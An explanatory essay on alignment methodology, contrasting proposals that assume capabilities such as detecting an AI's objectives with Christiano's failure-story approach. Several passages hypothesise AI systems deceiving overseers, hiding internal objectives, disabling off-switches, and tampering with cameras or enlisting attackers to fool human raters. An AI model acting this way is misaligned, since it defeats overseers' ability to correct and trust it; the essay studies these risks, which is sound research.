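# Whether alignment research should assume capabilities or break them into testable parts

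## What it means for an alignment proposal to assume a capability

AI alignment is the study of how to make AI systems pursue the goals their developers intend. Part of the field is conceptual research, which relies mainly on argument, definition and thought experiment rather than measurement. Its proposals often state that if developers could read an AI's goals, or if the AI's planning sat in one identifiable place inside it, then a certain scheme would keep it safe. The "if" clause contains an *assumed capability*, which the proposal relies on without showing how to obtain it. The whole statement is a *sufficiency claim*, meaning a claim that the assumed capabilities would be enough to solve the stated problem. Researchers disagree about whether such claims organise the field's work or merely postpone the hard part.

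An exchange on the online forum LessWrong in April 2023 captures most of the disagreement. In *Towards a solution to the alignment problem via objective detection and evaluation*, Paul Colognese asked whether the ability to detect and evaluate an advanced AI's objectives would be enough to solve the alignment problem. He mostly set practical questions aside to study the idea in an idealised setting. A commenter wrote that the post felt like "building a castle in the air" because Colognese spent a lot of it assuming useful abilities, which was often not very interesting to read.

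The commenter said researchers should break the abilities they assume into much smaller pieces that they understand better individually. They should also be able to discover that an assumed ability is too hard to achieve or never made sense, and then assume something else. Otherwise, the commenter joked, the field would lose one of its big advantages over philosophers. There is a real difficulty behind the joke, because people have few occasions to drop a premise that nobody can check. In *Building AIs that do human-like philosophy*, Carlsmith raises the possibility that philosophy, and ethics above all, is especially hard to evaluate, even compared with other conceptual research.

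Colognese answered that he had meant the post to frame and motivate upcoming work on the concrete details. He also conceded that it felt "a bit empty as it stands" and that he could have spent the effort better elsewhere. The concrete work followed five months later, when *High-level interpretability* (Colognese, 2023) described a research agenda for detecting an AI's objectives that included experiments on maze-solving networks. So the two sides disagreed less than the phrase "castle in the air" suggests. Both wanted small, testable work in the end, but they differed over what the idealised argument contributes before that work begins.

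### The vocabulary

A neural network is a large arithmetic function. It takes an input as a list of numbers, passes it through a series of layers and produces an output, such as a word or a move in a game. The numbers that appear at a layer for a given input are its activations, and the fixed numbers that determine how one layer's activations produce the next layer's are the weights. Colognese, in another forum comment, described the network as a graph, with the activation spaces as nodes and the weights as edges. During training, a program runs the network on many examples, scores the outputs and adjusts the weights slightly to improve the scores. Because nobody writes the resulting procedure by hand, a trained network's goal can't be looked up the way a programmer looks up a line of code.

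Interpretability is the study of what a trained network represents and computes, by examining its internals. One of its simplest tools is the probe, a small model that predicts some fact from the network's activations. To make one, researchers run the network on many inputs, record the activations, label each input by whether the fact holds, and fit the probe to the labels. If the probe also succeeds on new inputs, the activations carry the information, but this doesn't show what the network does with it. *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence* (2025) points out that an AI that believes a war has occurred is in a very different state from an AI that has war as its goal. A probe for the concept of war might respond to both.

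The *objective* of a system is the criterion by which its internal machinery selects actions that lead to a target outcome. An old-fashioned chess program generates possible moves, scores the positions they lead to and picks the best, and a programmer can point to the scoring rule as its objective. Generating and comparing possible plans in this way is called search. Training might produce the same kind of process inside a network without anyone having designed it, which is called *learned search*. A system that runs such a search for an objective of its own is a mesa-optimizer. In April 2023 Colognese deliberately left "objective" undefined and relied on the intuitive notion. A second commenter on the post defined an objective as a future state of the world, or a probability distribution over such states, as represented in the system's own world model. A definition matters because nobody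 can test a detector of objectives without first saying what would count as finding one.

An AI's *overseer* is whoever or whatever trains it, inspects it and can shut it down. The overseer has two separate tasks. Outer alignment means specifying the right goal. If developers reward a cleaning robot whenever its camera registers no dirt, the robot can satisfy that specification by covering the camera, so the specification is wrong. Inner alignment means getting the trained system to pursue the specified goal. Even if the reward is flawless, the robot may learn a different objective that happened to earn the same reward in every room where it was trained.

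Hubinger and colleagues distinguish the base objective, the goal that training scores, from the mesa-objective, the goal of the learned search. *An observation about Hubinger et al.'s framework for learned optimization* rejects the idea that the two can agree at all. Colognese places his project within inner alignment. In his view, ideal detection methods would solve it, and governments would then have to regulate which objectives developers may instil.

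### The proposal step by step

Colognese starts from outcomes that rarely come about by chance, such as a working factory, a successful business or a new scientific discovery. A system that produces them will probably have to plan, and he uses the name "optimizing system" for any system that selects sequences of actions in that way. (In a footnote he adds that he should probably have kept the term "mesa-optimizer".)

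The first assumption is that an optimizing system achieves an outcome through an internal objective that is causally upstream of it, meaning that without the objective, the outcome would not have occurred. This assumption also requires the objective to exist for some time before the outcome does, so that an observer has time to find it. The second assumption is that if an AI deceives its overseer or otherwise escapes the overseer's control, it must have had an objective that corresponds to that result. Colognese writes that he doubts whether these assumptions hold as stated, and leaves a fuller analysis to later work.

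He then calls an objective good or bad if the overseer would judge its outcome good or bad. It is irreversibly bad if the outcome is an existential catastrophe, the loss of the power to shut the system down, deceptive behaviour or anything else that ends the overseer's control. He divides the alignment problem into two parts. Part (a) is to find a way of building optimizing systems that never successfully pursue an irreversibly bad objective, in training or in use. Part (b) is to ensure that they pursue good objectives and only rarely pursue bad ones. He allows rare bad objectives in part (b) because an overseer may need to see some in order to train against them, and a guarantee that none will ever arise may be out of reach.

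The table below lists the capabilities that Colognese assumes the overseer has. The right-hand column adds what would have to be true of networks, tools or institutions for anyone to have each one.

| Capability | What the overseer can do | What it depends on |
|---|---|---|
| Detection | Find every objective of every optimizing system that training produces, including objectives that change in deployment, before the outcome occurs | Objectives exist as identifiable internal states, and tools find all of them in time |
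| Evaluation | Judge whether pursuit of the detected objectives will lead to good, bad or irreversibly bad outcomes | Someone can translate an internal state into an outcome and foresee its consequences |
| Control | Shut down any such system before it achieves an irreversibly bad objective | The off-switch works, and someone uses it quickly enough |
| Objective Writing | Put objectives directly into a system and delete the ones detected | Objectives are separate enough from the rest of the network to edit |
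| Objective Selection Pressure | Train for systems that pursue good objectives | Training can act on what a system pursues as well as on how it looks |
| Future Objective Guarantees | Verify in advance whether a system will pursue bad objectives in deployment | A system's present internals settle how its objectives will develop |

Detection, Evaluation and Control together are supposed to solve part (a). Objective Writing or Objective Selection Pressure, depending on how developers build the system, is supposed to solve part (b). Under this arrangement, the overseer must constantly monitor every deployed system and retrain it when necessary. Future Objective Guarantees would remove that need and could make Control unnecessary, because an overseer who knew that a system would never adopt bad objectives would not have to be ready to stop it. Colognese thinks developers will need such guarantees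 before they can confidently build an AI that acts without human oversight.

### What follows by definition and what does not

The argument for part (a) is valid, and almost trivially so. Suppose that a system acquires an irreversibly bad objective at time *t*₀ and would achieve it at time *t*₃. By the definition of Detection, the overseer discovers the objective at some time *t*₁ before *t*₃. Evaluation classifies it correctly. By the definition of Control, the shutdown comes at some time *t*₂, also before *t*₃. The order is then

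*t*₀ < *t*₁ ≤ *t*₂ < *t*₃

and the outcome never arrives. The definitions also dispose of an obvious worry, that the AI might disable its off-switch first. Colognese counts removal of the switch among the irreversibly bad outcomes, so an overseer with the stated powers would detect that objective and act on it like any other. He excepts only the case in which the overseer loses the switch for some unrelated reason.

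The two ends of this timeline depend on facts about networks. The interval between *t*₀ and *t*₃ exists only if the first assumption is true. If a system produced a harmful outcome without first having an internal objective, Detection would have nothing to find. If a system formed an objective and achieved it within a second, the interval would be too short for a human overseer to use.

The second assumption links part (a) to what people actually fear. An assistant that has learned from thousands of small approvals to give answers that reassure its supervisors might mislead them badly without representing deception as an aim anywhere inside it. The overseer would find no deceptive objective and part (a) would hold as worded, but the supervisors would still be wrong about their own system. Colognese acknowledges that solving the problem as he states it does not rule out bad outcomes that do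 not come about through a corresponding objective.

Part (b) depends more heavily on facts. Objective Writing produces good objectives more or less by definition, but selection pressure does not, because it acts only on situations that occur in training. For other situations, Colognese relies on part (a). If the system adopts a bad objective in new circumstances during deployment, the overseer can shut it down and train a successor on data from those circumstances. Whether repeated repairs of this kind would make bad objectives rare can't be settled by definition, because it depends on how training generalises.

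Dividing the problem into (a) and (b) is also a choice of definition, and other writers define the problem differently. An overseer could satisfy part (a) by switching everything off. *What is it to solve the alignment problem* rules this out by requiring developers to avoid the bad forms of AI takeover without a major loss of access to the main benefits of superintelligent AI. Developers must also get a significant portion of those benefits from the dangerous agents themselves. A set of capabilities can be enough to solve the problem under one definition but not the other, so a claim that the set is sufficient is only as informative as the definition it relies on.

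Colognese argues that the overseer has to look inside the system. Two systems with different objectives can behave identically on any fixed set of inputs. Colognese thinks testers should search for inputs on which the two would diverge, but a capable deceptive system may recognise that it is in training and produce whatever looks good to the overseer. In the worst case, the overseer must treat all outward behaviour as corrupted evidence. Ordinary training makes this worse because it selects on the overseer's own observations, and so favours systems that look good whether or not they are. Examining the internals might distinguish the two kinds of system, provided that an objective has to be present inside a system before its outcome can occur.

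One could object that a sufficiently capable system would also disguise its internals. Colognese accepts that it might, and replies that the tools must therefore detect the deceptive objective before the system hides it. The reply is consistent, but it makes Detection much more demanding, because a tool would have to detect objectives as they form rather than only read them accurately in a finished network.

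Evaluation can also fail. A network may represent an objective in a form so alien that no one can tell what outcome it points to, or the representation may leave out something that matters. Colognese gives the example of a predictive model that shows the overseer a video of people who look happy only because someone has forced them to. He suggests a weaker requirement for such cases, under which the overseer allows only objectives that it can evaluate as good and shuts a system down as soon as the system adopts one that the overseer cannot evaluate. Evaluation could then be much less capable, but the AI would be limited to simple goals and Detection would still have to be complete.

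The argument still has value. A valid sufficiency claim helps researchers see where to look, and this one shows that nearly all the difficulty lies in Detection and Evaluation. The commenter did not dispute that the conclusion followed, but objected that the premises already contained everything anyone would want to know.

### Structure, tools and the surrounding world

The condition "if we could read the AI's goals" combines several assumptions. The network must have goals in a form that someone could read, a method must exist that reads them correctly, and somebody must apply the method in time and be able to act on the answer. These are assumptions about the AI's structure, the available tools and the surrounding world, and evidence against one may not count against the others.

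An *assumed structure* is a claim about how a trained network is organised inside. Colognese's causally upstream objective is an example. John Wentworth's proposal to retarget an AI's search, which Colognese cites as one possible way to implement his own, relies on a more specific structure, a general-purpose search module that takes the current objective as an input. *How human-like do safe AI motivations need to be* describes a rival picture, found in some pessimistic arguments about alignment, in which present machine learning methods will leave AIs with a complex tangle of strange drives and heuristics that happened to earn reward in training. The commenter who proposed a definition of "objective" had a similar doubt about large language models, writing that a model's objectives will hardly be tractable if its world model, costs and planning form a "spaghetti ball". The commenter suggested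 building AIs whose architecture keeps the world model separate from the start. Structure is therefore partly a matter of design, but once a network has been trained, better tools will not find an objective that it does not contain.

Assumptions about tools concern what researchers can build. The clearest example in Colognese's scheme is the assumption that some interpretability method will find *all* of a system's objectives, since a method that found nine in ten would leave part (a) unproved. Tentative attempts to find objectives began before his post. *Trying to isolate objectives* describes a search through a deep reinforcement learning model, a network trained by reward, for the high-level structure that corresponded to its objective, and warns at the start that much of the approach had not been thought out well enough. Colognese proposed auditing games as a benchmark for such tools.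 In a typical auditing game, one team builds a model with a hidden property and another team tries to find it. In his version, a Blue Team claims to have a tool that detects or evaluates objectives, and a Red Team designs experiments to break it. He acknowledged that success on existing systems might not carry over to future ones.

Assumptions about the surrounding world concern time, institutions and conduct. A common one is that researchers will finish the alignment work before anyone builds the dangerous systems. *AI as a science, and three obstacles to alignment strategies* no longer considers this order feasible without an uncharacteristic theoretical triumph. Colognese's scheme also depends on this order, and on overseers who keep watching after deployment. He adds that governments would need access to the results of detection, directly or through the laboratories, to regulate which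 objectives developers instil.

An assumed capability can combine several assumptions, which matters most when something goes wrong. Suppose a team applies a detector to a network and finds no objective. The network may have none, the detector may be too weak, or the team may have looked for the wrong thing because its definition of an objective was confused. The team can't tell from the result alone which assumption to give up.

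### The questions in dispute

The exchange under Colognese's post leaves three questions open. The first is whether researchers should assume a capability before they know how to get it. Colognese's practice implies that they sometimes should, to find out how useful the capability would be and what else a solution would need. His critic saw little of interest in the exercise, and other researchers would rather assume as little as possible about how the network works.

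If alignment researchers assume a capability, they also need to decide how to break it into parts. "Detect all objectives" is too large for any single experiment. But testing a much smaller part, such as whether a probe can locate one target in one small network, may provide little evidence about the capability the proposal needed.

When a part fails its test, the result may not show whether researchers should revise the tool, their picture of the network's structure, the definition of an objective or the whole scheme. The commenter gave two reasons for abandoning an assumption: the ability is too hard to achieve, or it never made sense. These call for different remedies, but a failed experiment can look the same in either case.

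## The case for assuming the capability first

Any program that runs on an ordinary computer would also run on one with unlimited speed and memory. If nobody can describe a program that would solve a problem even on the unlimited computer, then slow hardware isn't the obstacle, and researchers must be confused about what the program is supposed to do. Defenders of assuming a capability first think this is true of alignment, because nobody knows how to write a program that would reliably behave well even on the unlimited computer. Researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) call looking for an unlimited-computer solution before a practical one *unbounded analysis*. Assuming that an overseer can read an AI's goals is similar, but it assumes more, since extra computing power wouldn't by itself provide a way to read them.

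### Poe, Shannon and Deep Blue

In the 1830s an apparent chess-playing machine called the Mechanical Turk toured the United States. Edgar Allan Poe argued in an 1836 essay that a person must be hiding inside it. He was right, but part of his case was that no machine could play chess at all, which he thought could be proved mathematically. He wrote that wheels and gears can carry out a calculation because each step follows necessarily from the data, whereas no move in chess follows necessarily from the one before. Even if the machine's own moves did, he argued, the opponent's free choices would upset the sequence.

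He had noticed the real difficulty, which is that the possible continuations multiply with every move. His mistake was to suppose that a machine would have to know which moves were coming, when it only needs a rule that gives a reply to every position that could arise. Claude Shannon described such a rule in 1950. Give each finished game a value: +1 if White has won, 0 for a draw and −1 if Black has won. The value *V* of an unfinished position *p* then depends on the positions *p′* that one legal move can reach:

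*V*(*p*) = the largest *V*(*p′*) if White is to move

*V*(*p*) = the smallest *V*(*p′*) if Black is to move

A machine that works backwards from finished games can find a perfect move in any position. The calculation eventually ends, because a game counts as a draw after fifty moves without a capture or pawn move.

In 1950, Shannon estimated that there were about 10¹²⁰ possible chess games, and that a machine checking one every microsecond would need more than 10⁹⁰ years to choose its first move. So he also described programs that look a few moves ahead and estimate the value of the resulting positions, mostly by counting pieces. IBM's Deep Blue beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov, in 1997. By then, chips were much faster and researchers had developed several new ideas, such as alpha-beta pruning, which lets a program stop examining a move once it finds a reply that makes the move worse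 than one already examined.

An unbounded solution can leave most of the work undone, but after 1950 programmers knew what they were approximating. Counting pieces is a crude estimate of *V*, and a better estimate makes a better program. Poe had no such quantity to estimate, and a faster machine wouldn't have given him one. His contemporary Charles Babbage never finished building his general-purpose computer, but he worked out that an automaton could play any game of skill, and his memoirs describe a procedure that looked several moves ahead for a win.

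Image recognition passes the test as long as the training photographs are labelled well, even though engineers used machine learning to build programs that recognise cats without anyone ever stating what makes something a cat. The engineers could have said what to do with an unlimited computer: collect labelled photographs and test every program up to some length and running time until a short one fits the labels.

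In *Why Agent Foundations?* (2022), John Wentworth considers an AI trained on human judgements of which outcomes are good. Such training can fail at outer alignment if people mistake bad outcomes for good ones, and at inner alignment even if their judgements are perfect. More computing power would help the AI fit the judgements more closely, but it would fix neither problem.

### What a complete specification made visible

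The best-known unbounded design for a general AI is AIXI, which Marcus Hutter introduced in 2000 and which no physical computer could run. At each step, AIXI acts, then receives an observation and a numerical reward from its environment. To choose an action, it considers every program that could have produced its observations so far. It gives each program of length ℓ bits the weight 2^(−ℓ), so simpler explanations count for more. It then works out which way of acting would earn the most total reward on the weighted average, and takes the first action.

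AIXI was still useful to alignment researchers because Hutter had specified it completely. Critics could argue from the definition that it would try to seize control of its reward signal, and nobody could reply that they had misunderstood the design. Defenders of a vaguer design could have adjusted it after every objection.

The specification also reveals a gap in understanding. AIXI does its computing outside the world it acts on, so it can't represent the possibility of an anvil falling on the computer that runs it. The survey *Embedded Agency* (2019) covers the obstacles to a theory of agents that lack this separation. Such an agent has to rely on models small enough to fit inside the world they describe, and to reason about itself as a physical system whose parts can change or work against one another. Nobody has an unbounded solution for this kind of agent, which is the relevant kind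 for a developer who worries that an AI will tamper with its own hardware or off-switch.

### Choosing which tools to build

Sufficiency claims also help researchers decide what to work on. A team can ask whether the problem would go away if a proposed tool worked perfectly. If it wouldn't, improving the tool can't solve the problem by itself.

In *Why Agent Foundations?*, Wentworth gives an example in which engineers fear that a secure electronic device leaks information by radio. They redesign it until the leaked signal has zero correlation with the signals inside, but an adversary still extracts information with more complicated statistics. If the internal signal *X* is −1, 0 or 1 with equal probability and the leak is *Y* = *X*², the correlation is zero because the positive and negative cases cancel out. Yet *Y* always reveals whether *X* is 0, which is about 0.92 of the 1.58 bits in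 *X*. This device would pass a test with a perfect correlation meter. Zero mutual information would mean that the leak is statistically independent of the signal, so no analysis of the leak could reveal anything about the signal. The engineers could have learned all this before building a meter. By the same reasoning, even a perfect probe for a concept can't reveal an AI's goals by itself, because it doesn't separate what the AI believes from what it wants.

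This way of choosing has limits. A tool that would fail alone may be indispensable in combination with others, so a team should drop it only after considering what else might be available. A claim about a perfect tool also gives no information about a mediocre one. Some researchers instead rely on the claim that a tool is necessary. In *A transparency and interpretability tech tree*, the author has much hope only for futures with powerful tools for seeing what models are doing during training. If so, such tools would be worth building even if they were far from sufficient.

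In *The Plan − 2023 Version* (2023), Wentworth describes comparing many possible plans and working on the subproblems that block most of them, which he calls robust bottlenecks, rather than relying on any single plan. He suggests that someone who wanted to build a solid-state amplifier in 1940 should have found ways to make prototypes quickly and to visualise the electric fields inside them, since nearly any successful design would have needed both.

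*The Plan − 2022 Update* (2022) records that Wentworth had stopped assuming that developers should aim straight for an AI with human values. He now wanted to find out which targets an AI's internal concepts could express naturally, with candidates such as corrigibility, roughly a willingness to accept correction. His daily research hadn't changed at all, and he took this as a sign that he had picked a robust bottleneck, a problem that matters under many plans. It could also mean that the research was still too far from any target for the choice to make a difference.

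### Knowing which structure to look for

A researcher studying a network's internals has to decide what to count as a part, such as single neurons, directions in activation space or simple components of the weight matrices. In *The Plan − 2023 Version*, Wentworth complains that researchers mostly pick whatever is easy to measure. The parts they pick turn out to be polysemantic, meaning that one part responds to several unrelated things. He compares this to describing a network as a decision tree. The tree would have to be enormous, and the researcher might conclude that the network is hopelessly complicated when the problem was the choice of a tree. If theory could identify the right parts in advance, researchers wouldn't have to catalogue thousands of wrong ones.

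He hopes to find them through natural abstraction, the idea that many different minds in the same environment will use much the same concepts. His standard example is a gas in a box. Tiny errors in anyone's knowledge of the molecules grow with every collision, so after a short time the energy, the number of molecules and the volume contain all the information that still helps predict the gas's behavior. This is true for both a human and a superintelligence, because it depends on the physics of the gas.

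Wentworth and his collaborator David Lorell have formalized part of this idea with what they call natural latents. A summary Λ of two parts of a system, *X*₁ and *X*₂, is a natural latent if, at least approximately, the parts are independent once Λ is known and Λ can be worked out from either part alone. The first condition ensures that Λ contains everything the two parts share, and the second that it contains nothing else. If trained networks store summaries of this kind, interpretability researchers would know what to search for. Wentworth would then use the AI's own concepts to rewrite its goal.

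He also defends theory with an analogy to engineering. Engineers in 1600 who wanted a mile-high tower would have reached it faster by testing materials, learning how structures carry loads, and combining the results near the end than by putting up ever taller buildings. He adds that people who experiment without a good theory often don't measure what they think they are measuring. In 2023 he wrote that he would switch to assembling a practical solution only if about 18 to 24 months remained.

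An essay in the Transformer Circuits Thread, where Anthropic's interpretability researchers publish their work, defends the opposite order, in which careful study of small parts lets researchers later study larger structures without fooling themselves. Some of Wentworth's own evidence fits this order. He cites Chris Olah's early pictures of what individual neurons respond to as proof that networks contain structure people can understand. Olah may have broadly expected to find such structure, and Wentworth thinks that expectation came from biology, but Olah found the structure by looking at neurons.

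The claim that theory is faster can now be compared with results. In the original version of *The Plan* (2021), Wentworth gave his approach a better than even chance of working in time. A year later he disclosed that his private estimate had been eight years, with about three for the core concepts and five for turning them into practice, though he expected the two phases to overlap. He had hoped to have efficient algorithms for computing natural abstractions in simulated environments by mid-2022, but that "basically didn't happen". An attempt on the Game of Life, a simple grid-based simulation, mostly failed, although a more limited calculation in an image-generating network went well. He noted that theory running ahead of practice can be a sign that it is losing touch with reality.

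On that estimate, the core concepts should have been ready around the end of 2024. *The Plan − 2025 Update* (2025), Wentworth's latest yearly statement, presents natural latents as a major foothold and describes the search for the next one as wide open. The less understood half of the problem is how networks represent the structure of their environment, which interpretability would need. A commenter on the update compared the work to the science Francis Bacon criticised for jumping from a few examples to a general theory. The slow progress is only weak evidence against the claim of speed, because very few people have tried. Shallow Review's *Natural abstractions* entry estimates that the whole agenda has one to ten full-time researchers, and lists Colognese among them.

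### Signs that an assumption is empty

Defenders of unbounded analysis know that it can produce impressive-looking work with nothing in it, and they have suggested ways to notice.

A philosopher might write that a perfect chess program should choose the move with the greatest ideal goodness, and represent ideal goodness by a Greek letter. A programmer implementing this could write the code that displays the board and reads the opponent's moves, using random numbers for goodness until she gets to that module, and only then discover that she has no idea what to put in it. She could have found this out sooner, without running the program, by trying to write the central step on a whiteboard. The test is whether someone could write the procedure down for an unlimited computer without calling on an oracle that supplies the missing answer.

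A residual term can also hide a confusion. Suppose a researcher wants to extend AIXI to an agent that can damage itself. The researcher writes a formula that adds up the effects of the agent's actions on the outside world, plus a term *R* for the effects of any action that changes or destroys the agent's own machinery. The formula looks complete, but the researcher hasn't explained how to compute *R*, which was the original problem.

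A milder warning sign is a paper that was too easy to write. If one convenient assumption makes a long-standing problem easy to solve, it has probably removed the part that made the problem hard. Researchers can fix this by stating exactly what the assumption removed and requiring the next attempt to handle it.

In *Why Agent Foundations?*, Wentworth proposes a stricter test for definitions. A good definition of a concept such as "goal" should let researchers prove, and confirm by experiment, that anything that meets it has the other properties people expect of goals.

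The objective-detection proposal does badly on these tests. Nobody could write the detection step on a whiteboard without a definition of "objective", and the main argument was easy because its conclusion followed from the definitions. Colognese's critic could therefore have made the same complaint using the defenders' own standards. The defenders would first define the missing term, and only later look for smaller capabilities.

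### Tiling agents

MIRI's work on self-modifying AI is an example of repeated repairs of this kind. A tiling agent builds a successor with the same goal, which builds another, like identical tiles spreading over a floor. The work tries to describe the simplest agent that would have good reasons to approve such a successor.

One solution is to let the agent simulate its successor exactly and approve it if the results are good. This works, but it doesn't explain how AIs could improve themselves, which is what researchers hoped to understand. The agent must be larger than its successor to contain a full simulation of it, so each generation would be smaller than the last. Researchers therefore also required the agent to approve a successor at least as capable as itself without knowing its exact actions in advance. They called this Vingean reflection, after the novelist Vernor Vinge, who observed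 that he couldn't predict what characters smarter than himself would do.

The next version used logic. Both agents follow a rule that they take an action only if they can prove, in a formal system *T*, that it achieves the goal. The first agent doesn't have to foresee what its successor will do. It can reason that the successor will act only on a proof that the action achieves the goal, and conclude that the action will achieve it. But this conclusion needs a principle that *T* would have to prove about itself:

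if *T* proves φ, then φ is true

By Löb's theorem, a formal system *T* can prove "if *T* proves φ, then φ is true" only if it can already prove φ. A consistent system therefore can't prove in general that the statements it proves are true. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Marcello Herreshoff named this difficulty the Löbian obstacle in *Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI* (2013). An agent can trust a successor that reasons in a weaker system, but then the system gets weaker with every generation, much as the simulated agents shrank in size.

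This time the simplified problem revealed an unexpected source of trouble. The trouble might still be an artefact of the logic, since real agents rarely prove anything about their plans, and people who care about safe successors don't particularly care whether the guarantee is a proof. MIRI responded by asking critics to show how an agent that reasons with probabilities would avoid the problem. Scott Garrabrant and colleagues later made some progress in *Logical Induction* (2016), which gives a computable method for assigning probabilities to mathematical statements. The method learns, in a precise sense, to trust its own future judgements, but it is far too slow to use and isn't a complete tiling agent.

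Wentworth restates the problem again in *The Plan − 2023 Version*. He wants a function that takes a low-level physics simulation and determines whether it contains anything that reliably copies itself, as a bacterium does, even though no copy matches the original atom for atom. He thinks about 80 percent of the problem is defining what it means for one thing to be a copy of another, which makes it a problem about abstraction. This version is closer to physical reality than the earlier ones, but it replaces MIRI's question of when an agent should trust its successor with the question of when an observer should count something as a successor. Answering the new question could leave MIRI's unanswered.

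### When a simplification can come out again

Philosophers of science have studied the same difficulty in physics. Ernan McMullin's *Galilean Idealization* (1985) discusses Galileo's practice of ignoring complications such as air resistance, which later scientists could add back. McMullin thought such corrections count in a model's favour when the model itself shows how to make them, as Niels Bohr's model of the atom did. In 1913 Bohr treated the nucleus as infinitely heavy and predicted that a certain constant would be exactly 4 times as large for ionised helium as for hydrogen. The spectroscopist Alfred Fowler objected that measurements gave 4.0016. When Bohr used the real masses of the nuclei, the same model gave 4.00163.

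Michael Weisberg's *Three Kinds of Idealization* (2007) distinguishes three practices. In Galilean idealisation, scientists simplify a problem to make it manageable and intend to remove the simplifications later. In minimalist idealisation, they keep only the factors that make a difference to the result and don't plan to add the others. In the third, they build several simplified models that contradict one another, because no single model serves every purpose.

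Shannon's unlimited computer was a Galilean idealisation. Programmers removed it by limiting how far the program looks ahead and estimating the rest, and the results still recognisably approximated perfect play. AIXI's separation from its environment is harder to remove. AIXI considers only environments that a program could generate, and no program can compute AIXI, so none of those environments contains AIXI itself. No term in the formula can be adjusted to include it. The separation could be called a minimalist idealisation, but only for questions where an agent's physical existence makes no difference. The two versions of the tiling problem, one in logic and one in probabilities, come closest to Weisberg's third practice. A difficulty that appears in both is less likely to be an artefact of either.

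Wentworth gives a condition under which an approximation does no harm. Suppose that a stand-in *U′* never differs from the true measure *U* by more than ε. Let *x′* be the best option according to *U′* and *x\** the best according to *U*. Then

*U*(*x′*) ≥ *U′*(*x′*) − ε ≥ *U′*(*x\**) − ε ≥ *U*(*x\**) − 2ε

so choosing by the stand-in costs at most 2ε. The trouble starts when *U′* is badly wrong in some region, because a strong optimiser will tend to go there. By this standard researchers can safely postpone a simplification if relaxing it slightly changes the answer slightly. The assumption that an overseer detects *every* objective doesn't behave like that, since a single miss can undo the guarantee.

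### How far the chess comparison goes

The rules of chess are exact, so two people who disagree about Shannon's procedure can look up what counts as checkmate. A programmer who is unsure of a method for estimating positions can test it by having the program play a thousand games and counting the wins. Later programs learned their own estimates from wins and losses, without anyone having to explain what makes a position good.

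"Objective" has no agreed definition. One commenter defined it as a future state represented in the AI's world model, which implies that a system without a world model has no objective. A definition based on how internal machinery selects actions might give it one. An obvious alternative is to look for any part of the world that fits the description of a program maximising some quantity. In *The Plan − 2023 Version*, Wentworth reports testing a related but much simpler idea. He searched for a small probabilistic model embedded in a set of equations that biologists use to describe how the bacterium *E. coli* moves towards food. The search was extremely unstable numerically, and he concluded that the definition had left out constraints that people rely on without noticing. As defenders would predict, trying to make the idea exact exposed a fault in it, but the fault appeared when he applied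 the definition to a model of a real organism.

Alignment researchers are therefore closer to Poe's position than to Shannon's, and defenders can say that this is why they should work on definitions. Whether this work succeeds depends on whether "agent" and "objective" have exact definitions. Alex Altair (2025), in *Agent foundations*, argues by analogy with computability that they do. He doubts that Alan Turing ever got stuck on a problem in his 1936 paper that an experiment would have solved, and notes that people designed general-purpose programming languages before they had machines to run them. Altair finds it hard to see how experiments would bear on his own work, because he thinks researchers already have the information they need about agents and just don't understand it yet.

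One commenter under his post objected that computation may be unusually easy to formalise, and that people remember the elegant theories that turned out useful and forget the many that didn't. Another commenter replied with a list of concepts that came largely from thought, including Galileo's relativity and information theory, and pointed out that most experiments are forgotten too. These examples show that the method sometimes works, but neither commenter had a count of the failures. The chess example doesn't settle the matter either, because the game's inventors had already defined winning.

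## The case for assuming as little as possible about the network

Colognese's detector works only if trained networks contain objectives, and Wentworth's natural latents help only if networks store such summaries. In *My research methodology* (2021), Paul Christiano observes that most techniques for keeping an AI safe depend on what neural networks happen to learn, how they generalise and how they change as they get bigger. He wanted a technique that would work however those facts turned out. Christiano ran the language model alignment team at OpenAI before founding the Alignment Research Center (ARC), a non-profit that does theoretical research.

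He calls an AI egregiously misaligned if it strategically deceives its developers and resists their attempts to correct it. He is looking for a training algorithm that avoids this and is also competitive, so that developers don't lose much capability or money by using it. He alternates between proposing an algorithm and looking for a *failure story*, a concrete and plausible account of how the algorithm could produce a dangerous system. If the story is consistent with everything he knows about the world, he repairs or discards the algorithm, even if the story is unlikely.

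Christiano accepts that there may be no algorithm that meets this standard, but he thinks aiming for it could make the research easier. Thinking of one way an algorithm could fail is often quicker than finding out how it behaves in practice. Researchers can use very simple or extreme test cases, because an algorithm that is supposed to work everywhere has to work there too. They also don't need to know what future AI will look like, or how soon it will arrive, if they have considered a wide range of possibilities. Unlike unbounded analysis, which assumes unlimited computing power, Christiano's approach keeps the limit on computing power but assumes no guarantee about what training will produce.

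### Three algorithms and their failure stories

His first example is training on human feedback. An AI sees the world through cameras and controls some machinery. It learns to predict what the cameras will show after any series of actions. People watch the predicted videos and rate them, and a second model learns to predict the ratings. The AI then searches for plans whose videos should get high ratings.

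In the failure story, the AI comes to understand the world better than the raters do. Some plans would give it influence in ways that its model represents but nobody could notice in a video. It could use that influence to tamper with the cameras and show a fictional future that looks better than any real one. Since the search looks for high ratings, it picks such a plan. Christiano adds details to see whether the story still makes sense. An AI that designs a computing cluster might change configuration files, creating security holes that nobody understands, and send a harmless-looking email that enlists an outside attacker. He thought such cheating was likely eventually but far from certain, and that was enough to reject the algorithm, which relied on people being able to judge an outcome from what they can see. The failure doesn't depend on learned search, since the designers built the search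 themselves.

*Iterated amplification* is meant to fix this by giving the raters AI assistants, which could point out consequences the raters had missed. A person with several assistants can answer harder questions than a person alone. Developers train the next assistant to reproduce those better answers, then repeat the process. Christiano groups it with AI debate, in which AIs argue before a human judge.

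In the second failure story, the AI has knowledge that the assistants can't reach. It learns from a huge number of videos, while training tries out many possible physical models and keeps a good one. That model can predict things no camera records, such as what code is running on someone's computer. Finding the model took far more work than the trained AI can do when it answers a question, and the intermediate results are too numerous to store in its weights, so there seems to be no way to divide the work into pieces that assistants could do or check. If the developers refuse to use the model, they lose valuable predictions and their AI isn't competitive. If they use it, the AI may choose a plan in which computers outside the cameras' view hack the cameras, and the assistants won't be able to tell. This contradicts the assumption that people can check any judgement by dividing it into smaller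 ones.

*Imitative generalization* changes what training looks for. Instead of finding a model of the world that nobody understands, it searches for a description *z* that people can understand and use to make the same predictions. One way to write the score of a description is

score(*z*) = log *P*(*z*) + Σ log *P*(*yᵢ* | *xᵢ*, *z*)

where *P*(*z*) is how plausible people find the description, and each term in the sum measures how well someone relying on it predicts an observation *yᵢ* from its context *xᵢ*. If the search succeeds, people could use *z* to work out whether someone had hacked the camera.

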